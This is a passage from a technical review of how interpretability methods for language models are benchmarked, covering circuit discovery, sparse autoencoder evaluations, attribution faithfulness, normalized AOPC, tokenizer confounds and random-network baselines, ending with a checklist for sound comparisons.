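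One small artificial model is weak evidence for a general ranking. Exact patching also ran on fewer examples because it takes more compute, and it tests connections one at a time, so it can miss effects that appear only when several change together. In their own comparison on 16 of the compiled models, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC, a slower search method, and attribution patching with integrated gradients ranked near the top, while plain attribution patching was far behind. On MIB's known circuit, however, plain attribution patching scores the same as one of the two integrated-gradient versions.

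### Finding a concept in a vector

The second track starts from a small causal model of how the network might solve a task. For 17 + 25, the causal model includes a variable for carrying the one. Replacing this carry of 1 with the carry of 0 from 30 + 47 changes the causal model's output from 42 to 32. A method has to find features of the network's internal vector that have the same effect on the network's output when swapped. Its score is the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer the causal model predicts.

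In the multiple-choice tasks, the causal model separates the position of the right option from its letter. Suppose the right answer is D in the original, while the counterfactual labels its options E, Z, F and L, and the third is right. Swapping in the position from the counterfactual should produce C, the letter of the third option in the original. Swapping in the letter from the counterfactual should produce F.

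One of the methods uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites a vector $x$ as a long list of features $h$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$h=\text{ReLU}(W_E x+b_E),\qquad \hat x=W_D h+b_D$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In the basic version, training minimizes $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$, which penalizes the reconstruction error and the total size of the feature activations. Researchers hope that each feature will then represent one understandable thing. Training an SAE requires no labels, but someone still has to work out what its features mean.

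MIB compares SAE features with neurons (the individual numbers in a vector), principal components, the whole vector and DAS. For the neurons, components and SAE features, a mask trained on the task selects which ones to swap. The table shows results for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

| Features | Option position (ARC) | Option letter (ARC) | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
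|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74 (84) | 88 (99) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| Neurons | 69 (82) | 85 (100) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Principal components | 72 (83) | 84 (100) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 53 (57) |
| SAE features | 55 (67) | 74 (94) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Whole vector | 47 (72) | 68 (100) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |

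DAS does best on average in every column, as expected, since it builds its features to maximize this score. Comparing SAE features with neurons is more informative because both use the same kind of trained mask. SAE features are no better than neurons for any of the six variables. For the three city attributes, as in RAVEL, an intervention that does nothing would score about 50, and SAE features score barely above that for country.

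MIB's method of swapping SAE features may explain some of the gap. It leaves in place the part of the original vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so any information about the variable in that part is not swapped. The test is still fair, because failing to capture that information in its features is a weakness of the SAE.

The carry results depend heavily on the choice of counterfactual. When Mueller and colleagues used pairs such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, they seemed to find the carry in Llama's middle layers. But the answers to these sums are 92 and 82, so copying the tens digit of the answer has the same effect as copying the carry. With random pairs, the apparent success disappeared. The researchers suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way these methods can't capture.

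### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop invited researchers to improve on these results. According to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, four teams entered ten methods. Three teams entered eight methods for circuits between them, and the fourth entered two for concepts.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing circuit methods. Their best version averages the scores from three kinds of attribution patching with those from a learned mask that starts from attribution scores. Nikankin and colleagues noticed that a connection can seem helpful in one sample of the data and harmful in another. They scored connections on repeated samples, dropped those whose scores kept changing sign, and controlled how many helpful connections they selected from the rest.

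The table gives CPR on the private IOI test. The baselines are Mueller and colleagues' private-test results, because the baselines in the shared-task findings match their public-test results.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, steps between inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 3.03 | 2.04 |
| Exact patching | 2.39 | 1.20 | – | – |
| Combined methods (Mondorf) | 2.43 | 1.88 | – | – |
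| Filtered connections (Nikankin) | 1.89 | 1.71 | 3.01 | 2.39 |

Combining methods helped on both models tested, while filtering clearly helped only on Llama. Filtering's CMD was generally as good as the strongest baselines', but it was worse on multiple choice with Llama (0.45, compared with 0.12 for plain attribution patching). A third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. This worked well for IOI on GPT-2 (a CMD of 0.02) and badly on Qwen (0.57).

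Hirlimann and colleagues, the only team on the concept track, added nonlinear steps to DAS. On Llama, their simpler version raised the average score from 75 to 84 for continent and from 58 to 70 for country, but the score for the carry went from 54 to 53. Arad and colleagues caution that a nonlinear method that is flexible enough can find almost any feature, including ones the model doesn't have. A control task with arbitrary labels would help test for this, as it did for probes and DAS.

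The shared task had too few entries to show much about which approach is best in general. Mondorf and colleagues' scores cover only three of the eleven combinations of model and task, and nobody submitted results for ARC or IOI on the concept track.

### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

MIB tests SAEs on a few concepts chosen in advance. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compare SAEs on eight measures in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, each with about 4,000 to 65,000 features, on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

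| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the rebuilt vector replaces the original |
| Automated interpretation | Whether a language model can describe a feature and then predict which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features are enough to classify a concept such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | Whether a feature has unexplained gaps, such as "starts with S" missing some S-words |
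| RAVEL | Whether swapping features changes one fact about a city and leaves the others alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology but not of other subjects |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting gender features stops a profession classifier from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the features for one class harms only that class's probe |

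Developers had mostly judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by how well they rebuild a model's internal vectors with few active features. One measure, loss recovered, compares the model's prediction loss when it uses the original vector, the rebuilt vector or a vector of zeros. If those losses are 2, 2.5 and 12, the score is (2.5 − 12)/(2 − 12) = 0.95. A high score doesn't show that the features mean anything. An SAE with unlimited features could rebuild every vector perfectly by using a separate feature for each possible input.

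SAEBench confirms that how well an SAE reconstructs vectors is a poor predictor of how it does on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller sets of features inside larger ones, reconstructed vectors slightly worse than other types but did best on five of the eight measures. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that simple baselines beat SAEs on several tasks.

*CE-Bench* (2025) measures the interpretability of features by comparing how they respond to pairs of contrasting stories, which takes fewer resources than asking a language model to judge the features. Its scores have a rank correlation of over 0.7 with SAEBench's. This is good evidence that it can replace SAEBench for some purposes, but not that either benchmark measures the right thing.

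Steering is a more practical test of whether a feature can make a model write about a chosen concept. *AxBench* (2025) gives a model ordinary instructions and checks whether a method can work the concept into its answers. Simple baselines, including asking for the concept in the prompt, steered the model better than SAEs did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted this in *Steering LLMs?*. When a supervised procedure selected and labelled the features, SAEs came close to the benchmark's reference method, LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. This suggests that choosing the wrong features caused much of the earlier failure. But the improved result depends on labels, and a main attraction of SAEs was that they didn't need them.

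### How reliable the SAE scores are

David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, later audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). Chanin repeated each test with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and tried three kinds of test on artificial data. That data came from 16,384 known features, so Chanin could calculate how well each of 35 SAEs had recovered them.

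The table gives the average score of one Gemma SAE, the smallest difference between two single runs that is reliable at the 95 percent level, and the rank correlation with true quality on the artificial data. The first column includes the number of features each test used.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
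| The same with 113 datasets instead of 5 | 0.763 | 0.004 | – |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 | – |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 | – |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 | – |
| TPP, 500 features | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

SCR and TPP were poor measures of SAE quality. With 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. With 10 features, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation with quality was 0.65, but it ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 on variants of the artificial data. TPP's correlation of 0.60 is not reassuring either, because the correlation was higher (0.71) on features the SAEs were not expected to have learned. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

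These failures weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP are two of the five measures on which they did best. The RAVEL and sparse probing results still support them, and the audit did not cover feature absorption.

Small differences between SAEs are even harder to measure. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured how well the SAE reconstructed the model's activations. On several other scores, a different variant did best in each of the three training runs. A developer who runs the benchmark once on similar SAEs may choose between them by chance.

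The artificial data can't settle whether a measure's scores are right for a real language model, because nobody knows the model's true features. The data gives stronger evidence when a measure fails, because a measure that ranks a perfect answer below flawed ones in a simple setting is unlikely to be reliable in a harder one.

### Scores for single features

Attribution methods can also rank SAE features by importance. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared such rankings with the effects of intervening on the features in GPT-2 Small. They trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from SAE features, then scored the features with integrated gradients, gradient × input and SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over different combinations of other features. To intervene, they deleted or strengthened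 each feature and measured whether GPT-2 became more likely to continue with "wonderful" than with "awful".

For the nonlinear probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of them predicted whether a feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful". The plain weights of the linear probe predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that their rankings identify the features that matter.

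The correlations may also be low because the attribution methods explain the probe, while the interventions change GPT-2's output. A method could explain the probe perfectly and still fail this test if GPT-2 relies on different features. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because researchers usually want to explain the language model, but the comparison can't separate attribution errors from differences between the probe and the model.

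They also used minimal pairs in which the cause of the change was known. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79 percent of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, it did so 52 percent of the time, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. It may also be hard for any method to highlight a feature that the edited sentence no longer activates, much as saliency methods can't highlight a missing word.

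Even a feature with an obvious meaning may have a different causal role in another SAE. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied features that respond to just one word and its variants. Deleting such a feature significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 layers tested. In the LlamaScope family of SAEs, however, the word returned to nearly its old rank 96 to 98 percent of the time, while features from two other families were harder to replace. This difference appeared even between SAEs for the same language model, so the result of a deletion test depends partly on the SAE's training.

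### The case for sparse autoencoders

The negative results mostly concern concepts that researchers had already chosen. If someone has labelled examples of singular and plural nouns, a probe or DAS can use them directly, while an SAE is trained without labels. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. A researcher can read the texts that activate an SAE's features and notice a distinction that no one had thought to annotate. Researchers can then reuse the same features to study many other questions.

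Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, which reviews 138 studies. They recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe for a known property, and starting with directions found in the model's own vectors for steering. They see a stronger case for SAEs when a reusable set of fine-grained features helps with discovery or with comparisons across many questions.

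Their review also explains why studies of SAEs can seem to contradict one another. It separates four questions: whether an SAE recovers the true structure, whether its features have clear meanings, whether the model uses them, and whether they help with a task. For instance, a feature for a text's language helps make a model answer in that language, but removing the same information improves the results of a search engine that matches texts by meaning across languages. Neither finding shows how the original model uses the feature.

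Some comparisons also change more than the features. In one test of steering a model into a chosen language, a difference between average vectors scored 84.5 at layer 20, and the same method applied to SAE features scored 42.3 at layer 25. Because the layers differed, Lamsiyah and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to the SAE.

The benchmarks described here barely test discovery. MIB, AxBench and most of SAEBench begin with a concept that someone chose. Automated interpretation begins with the features themselves, but it checks only whether a description predicts when a feature is active. Chanin cites work showing that random features can match trained SAEs on this measure, and another study which found that two SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds share only about 30 percent of their features. In a fair test of discovery, researchers would use a feature nobody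 had looked for to predict how the model will behave on new text, then compare their accuracy with that of predictions based on neurons or random features.

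## Comparing scores across models

Wang and colleagues ranked models by benchmark score. They used MAP to measure how consistent a model's explanations are under rewording, and whether RoBERTa-base or RoBERTa-large scored higher depended on the saliency method. The table gives MAP for RoBERTa-base, then RoBERTa-large, for every combination they tested.

| | Sentiment, English | Similarity, English | Reading, English | Sentiment, Chinese | Similarity, Chinese | Reading, Chinese |
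|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 64.1 / 40.6 | 65.3 / 49.7 | 66.9 / 18.0 | 51.5 / 43.6 | 62.1 / 58.1 | 67.9 / 61.9 |
| Attention | 69.2 / 75.9 | 73.6 / 75.4 | 55.0 / 76.0 | 69.5 / 67.9 | 71.3 / 67.0 | 61.4 / 48.8 |
| LIME | 61.0 / 62.9 | 70.5 / 71.8 | – | 56.6 / 53.0 | 74.8 / 74.3 | – |

In English, the larger model scores better with attention and LIME, and the smaller one scores better with integrated gradients. In Chinese, the smaller model scores better in all eight comparisons. A researcher who used only attention would conclude from the English data that larger models are more interpretable, and from the Chinese data that they are less so. The Chinese models are separate networks with the same names as the English ones, so the reversal could come from the language, the training text or the test items. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*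 (2026) argues for the claim in its title, and these results fit that claim well.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the LSTM is about as interpretable as the RoBERTa models, although it gets only 78.2 percent of the English sentiment items right, against 93.8 and 95.4 percent. They suggest that it generalizes poorly and so gives wrong answers even when its rationales are fairly reasonable. The plausibility scores for integrated gradients support their conclusion. Token-F1 on English sentiment is 36.9 for the LSTM, 37.4 for RoBERTa-base and 35.0 for RoBERTa-large. But with LIME, the LSTM is 4 to 7 points behind on both English classification tasks. With attention on English similarity, the LSTM is at chance level, while the RoBERTa models score 66.5 and 56.8.

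The LSTM and RoBERTa calculate attention differently. On sentiment, the LSTM's weights come from comparing a vector for the whole text with the vector of each word. RoBERTa's weights measure how much a special start token attends to each of the other tokens in the last layer, averaged over the attention heads. A difference between their attention-based scores could come from the formula as easily as from the model.

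*An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* reports a more consistent result for two sizes of ERNIE. With attention, ERNIE-base agrees with the human marks better than ERNIE-large on grammar (a token-F1 of 0.50 against 0.40) and reasoning (0.66 against 0.54). It also has a higher MAP in every category except knowledge (0.74 against 0.76). With integrated gradients, it scores higher on both measures in all five categories. Yet ERNIE-large predicts the missing word correctly more often in grammar, semantics and reasoning. Because both methods generally give the smaller model higher scores, this is better evidence than the RoBERTa comparison that larger networks are harder to explain. But both methods may just work less well on larger networks.

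### Accuracy, depth and confidence

The mismatch between human rationales and explanations of wrong answers is worst in Wang and colleagues' Chinese sentiment data. The three models reached 87 to 95 percent accuracy on test data from the same source as their training data, but only 60 to 63 percent on this dataset, so about 40 percent of the explanations concern a wrong answer. Scoring only the items that every model gets right would remove the mismatch, but would leave mostly easy items. MIB uses a simpler safeguard, scoring a model on a task only if it reaches 75 percent accuracy.

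Models also differ in the number and width of their layers. The base version of XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, has 12 layers with vectors of 768 numbers, and the large version has 24 layers with vectors of 1,024. By the last of 24 layers, each token's vector contains much information from other tokens, so a high attention weight on a token does not necessarily mean that the original word mattered. Wider vectors also give a probe more parameters to fit. CausalGym averages its scores over layers, so its results for small and large Pythia models are averages over different numbers of layers.

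A model's confidence directly affects its score on removal tests. Suppose removing the rationale lowers the predicted label's probability to 0.50, or chance, in two binary classifiers. If one started at 0.99 and the other at 0.70, their comprehensiveness scores are 0.49 and 0.20, even though the explanations were equally good.

### Normalized AOPC

The best and worst possible scores also depend on how a model combines its inputs. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with four tiny models, each of which has four inputs and outputs 1 when all of them are present. The paper's version of AOPC removes the inputs one at a time and averages the fall in the output over the four steps.

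| How the model computes its output | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Sum with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 if either of inputs 1 and 2 is present, plus 0.3 if either of 3 and 4 is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 if both of inputs 1 and 2 are present, plus 0.3 if both of 3 and 4 are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

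In the first model, a perfect explanation removes the inputs with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in that order. The output has fallen by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after the four steps, so the explanation's score, the average of these falls, is 0.75. In the second model, the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, so a perfect explanation scores 0.90. The perfect explanation of the first model scores lower only because that model relies on more inputs. The worst explanation of the last model scores higher than the best explanation of the model above it.

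Edin and colleagues' correction places each score between the limits for that model and that input:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible}-\text{lowest possible}}$$

Normalizing scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose an explanation method scores 0.70 on the first model and 0.75 on the second. The normalized scores are (0.70 − 0.50)/0.25 = 0.80 and (0.75 − 0.35)/0.55 = 0.73, so the method did better on the first model despite its lower raw score there.

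The highest possible AOPC differs just as much between real models. Edin and colleagues used eight attribution methods to test twelve classifiers derived from BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which were released in 2018 and 2019. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

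Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, measures how much the correction changed the rankings. The rankings of models by comprehensiveness before and after the correction correlated at 0.71 to 0.93 on four datasets, but at only 0.25 on AG-News, a set of news articles. For sufficiency, the correlation was 0.43 to 0.72 on four datasets and 1.0 on the fifth. The rankings of methods changed less, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. This is expected because all methods share the same limits on a given text and model, so their order can change only through averaging over texts.

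Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues, including one by Hase and colleagues, that compare uncorrected AOPC scores across models. Edin and colleagues recommend correcting the scores even when comparing copies of one model trained with different random seeds.

Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of removal, which is feasible only for very short texts. For longer texts, an approximate search builds the order token by token and keeps only the best few partial orders at each step. Keeping five partial orders, the search took about a minute on BERT for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for 512 tokens. AG-News needed 1,000 partial orders before the limits stabilized, possibly because several words in its texts must be removed together before the prediction changes.

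The correction makes models more comparable but does not make the test more valid. The search looks for the order of deletions that disturbs the model most, so a model that behaves erratically on masked text may get an upper limit that no faithful explanation should reach. Large differences also remain after the correction. On longer Yelp reviews, the best method had a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the methods' assumptions less well, such as the assumption that words contribute independently. If so, the score is lower because current methods explain this model badly, and a better method might close the gap.

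### Correcting for chance

Token-F1 scores must be corrected for chance when comparing models, just as when comparing tasks. With integrated gradients, Wang and colleagues' LSTM scores 68.2 on Chinese similarity, where chance is about 66.6, so it achieves only (68.2 − 66.6)/(100 − 66.6), or about 5 percent, of the possible gain over chance. With the same method, RoBERTa-base scores only 42.1 on English reading comprehension, but it achieves about 35 percent of the possible gain because chance is about 10.4.

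When two models are scored on the same data, this correction keeps their order but changes the apparent size of the gap between them. RoBERTa-base scores 71.9 on Chinese similarity, only 3.7 points more than the LSTM. After the correction, RoBERTa-base achieves 0.16 of the possible gain, about three times the LSTM's share.

### Different tokenizers

*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024) evaluates five saliency methods on models trained on one language and models trained on about a hundred, using three tasks in each of five languages. The multilingual models were mBERT (the counterpart of BERT) and XLM-R. Accuracy was similar throughout, which removes a common confounder. The table gives comprehensiveness divided by the result for random token scores, so 1 is chance level and higher is better.

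| | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, one language | 1.53 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| mBERT | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.16 |
| RoBERTa, one language | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.10 |
| XLM-R | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.08 |

Explanations of mBERT are mostly more faithful than those of the single-language BERT models, but explanations of XLM-R are less faithful than those of the single-language RoBERTa models. Dividing by the random score complicates this comparison, because a small random score inflates the ratio. A rise from 0.10 to 0.16 gives a ratio of 1.6, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 gives only 1.4, although it covers much more of the possible gain.

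Zhao and Aletras first consider whether model size explains the difference. XLM-R has 278 million parameters and the English RoBERTa has 125 million. When they used the large version of XLM-R, with 550 million, its average disadvantage in sufficiency grew from 0.100 to 0.186, while its disadvantage in comprehensiveness stayed about the same. BERT-large also scored lower than BERT-base. But mBERT scores higher than the English BERT despite being larger (167 million parameters against 109 million), so size can't be the whole explanation.

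Their other candidate explanation is the tokenizer. XLM-R's tokenizer splits 26.1 percent of English words into pieces, compared with 7.6 percent for the English RoBERTa. Removal tests delete a fixed share of the tokens, so these splits affect how much of a word is deleted. For example, the Spanish BERT keeps "desagradable" ("unpleasant") as one token, while mBERT splits it into "desa", "grada" and "ble". Deleting one token removes the whole word from the Spanish BERT's input but only one of its three pieces from mBERT's. The gap between models also depends on the share of tokens chosen. mBERT's advantage over the Spanish BERT in sufficiency was 0.236 when the rationale contained 10 percent of the tokens and 0.027 when it contained half.

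Across three languages and both families, the extra splitting by the multilingual tokenizer correlated at −0.91 with the multilingual model's advantage in comprehensiveness. This correlation comes from only six data points in two clusters, one for each family. The XLM-R scores used here also match those of the large version, so size and tokenizer vary together.

In a more direct and convincing test, Zhao and Aletras gave XLM-R the French RoBERTa's tokenizer and built embeddings for the new tokens from those the two vocabularies shared. The comprehensiveness of integrated gradients rose from 1.07 to 1.44, most of the way to the French RoBERTa's 1.67. For attention, it rose from 1.09 to 1.39, compared with the French RoBERTa's 1.57. The swap changed the embeddings as well as the token boundaries, and they tested only French, which they chose because it had the largest gap. Still, the results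 are good evidence that much of the difference in faithfulness came from tokenization.

The gaps nearly disappeared on soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness. Zhao and Aletras suggest that scores over the whole input are less sensitive to tokenization. However, Huang and Chan later found that the soft test rewards methods for keeping more text, which makes such small gaps hard to interpret.

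Adding up the scores of a word's pieces, as Wang and colleagues do for attention, lets researchers compare whole words, but it can favour words with many pieces because each piece adds to the total.

### Saliency methods that disagree about one model

Different methods often give different explanations of the same model, so the choice of method matters. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022), which covers several types of data, found a median rank correlation of less than 0.5. For text, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) found little correlation between methods, especially on a transformer. In two of its examples, the average Kendall correlation across all methods was 0.01 and 0.05, which means the methods ranked the words almost independently.

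Researchers have used rank correlations between explanations to test faithfulness, reasoning that faithful explanations of the same model should agree. Some argued that attention is not a faithful explanation because it correlates poorly with gradients, while others used the same kind of evidence to defend it. *Order in the Court* (2021) objects that a rank correlation measures quality only if one of the rankings is known to be correct. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* adds that there may be no single ideal explanation, and that similar explanations can have poorly correlated rankings.

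Two methods can agree completely on the most important words and still have a Kendall correlation near zero. Suppose they pick the same top two words in a text of 20, in the same order, and rank the other 18 at random. Of the 190 pairs of words, 37 include at least one of the top two, and the methods order all of those the same way. Agreements and disagreements on the remaining 153 pairs cancel out on average, so the expected correlation is 37/190, or 0.19.

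Some disagreement between methods also has an identifiable source. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) found that methods systematically prefer different classes of words, and proposes comparing the phrases they select instead of single tokens. Two methods that select different words in "the old author" may be pointing at the same phrase. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), which studies tabular data, argues that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, not because some are worse. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements. They interpret this to mean that anyone choosing a method must decide which requirements to give up.

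Agreement between methods does not prove faithfulness, as critics argue and Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment on GPT-2 showed. Disagreement is more useful as a warning, because if two methods rank two models in opposite orders, as they do for RoBERTa, neither ranking can be attributed to the models alone.

When comparing decoders, evaluators must also choose whether to explain the next word or the prompt's influence on the whole answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that a generated word depends on both the prompt and the text the model has already written. The two explanations can therefore differ, even with the same method. Suppose one model answers "Paris" and another answers "The capital of France is Paris". A method may attribute the second model's "Paris" largely to the earlier words in its answer and only a little to the prompt. That would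 be correct for the next word, but it wouldn't show that the prompt had less influence on the second model's answer.

### Random networks and repeated training

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found "activity" that seemed to reflect the people's emotions, because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) collects similar cases from interpretability research, in which saliency methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights.

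Their remedy is a null model, a version of the network that lacks the mechanism under study. The simplest has the same architecture but random weights. A researcher runs the full analysis on the trained network and on B random ones, then calculates

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

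Méloux and colleagues compared probes on a trained BERT with probes on 100 versions with random weights. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but the trained model was not significantly better than the random versions at any layer. For parts of speech, it was significantly better only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, because a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech and survives a pass through random layers. Training may also have added information about sentiment, since the trained model's advantage grew in later layers, though it was never significant.

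They also tested the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on the latitude and longitude of places, this time randomizing the layers but keeping the trained embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation, and random layers reduced this to about 38 percent. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the final layers they were clearly better than the random ones. So the layers did learn something about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

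Comparing models requires a separate random baseline for each architecture. If one model scores 0.80 and its random version 0.70, while another scores 0.78 and its random version 0.60, the second has gained more from training despite its lower score. Holmes's winning rate would not show this because it only counts how often a model beats the others.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that beating a random network is a low bar. Several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well. In their smallest example, two internal units both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with either unit alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly when the other unit is set to 0. Both circuits have one unit, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. Setting each unit separately to 1 identifies the full circuit, since only the circuit with both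 units then predicts every output. If a search returned the first unit for one model and the second for another, the models might still be identical.

Training also adds variation. Méloux and colleagues cite evidence that a different random initialization can change explanations radically, and they ask researchers to report ranges over seeds, datasets and analysis choices. Wang and colleagues report single scores without ranges. Their two RoBERTa models score 52.9 and 52.7 token-F1 on English similarity with integrated gradients, and these scores don't show whether retraining both models would reverse the order.

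The 2026 BlackboxNLP reproducibility challenge focused on these concerns. The organizers invited researchers to re-examine published interpretability results by strengthening the baselines, removing parts of a method to see which ones matter, or testing other models, tasks and measures, and they welcomed negative results. In the BlackboxNLP call for papers, they also asked for random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on further datasets and model configurations. Submissions were due at the end of July for a workshop in Budapest in late October. The announcements contain no results.

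### Checks for a sound comparison

A higher score is evidence that one model is more interpretable only if the comparison rules out the other causes of the gap. The failures above suggest these checks:

1. Define the quantity under comparison. Joshi and colleagues note that papers use words such as "circuit" and "feature" for different quantities, and an attribution for a decoder can concern the prompt or the next word.
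2. Check accuracy first, and report right and wrong answers separately. Otherwise a plausibility score may mostly describe mistakes, as in the Chinese sentiment data.
3. Use several saliency methods, and make sure that each calculates the same thing in every model. Attention does not do so in an LSTM and RoBERTa.
4. Remove whole words, or the same amount of text, from every model's input. A fixed share of tokens penalizes a tokenizer that splits "desagradable" into three.
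5. Give the chance level and the lowest and highest possible scores for each model. An AOPC of 0.25 can be nearly perfect or poor.
6. Run the analysis on random versions of each model. BERT's sentiment probes looked successful until Méloux and colleagues did this.
7. Train each model several times and report the range, so that a gap of 0.2 points does not decide a ranking.
8. Repeat the comparison on other data, preferably in another language. With attention, RoBERTa-large had the higher MAP on all three English tasks and the lower MAP on all three Chinese ones.
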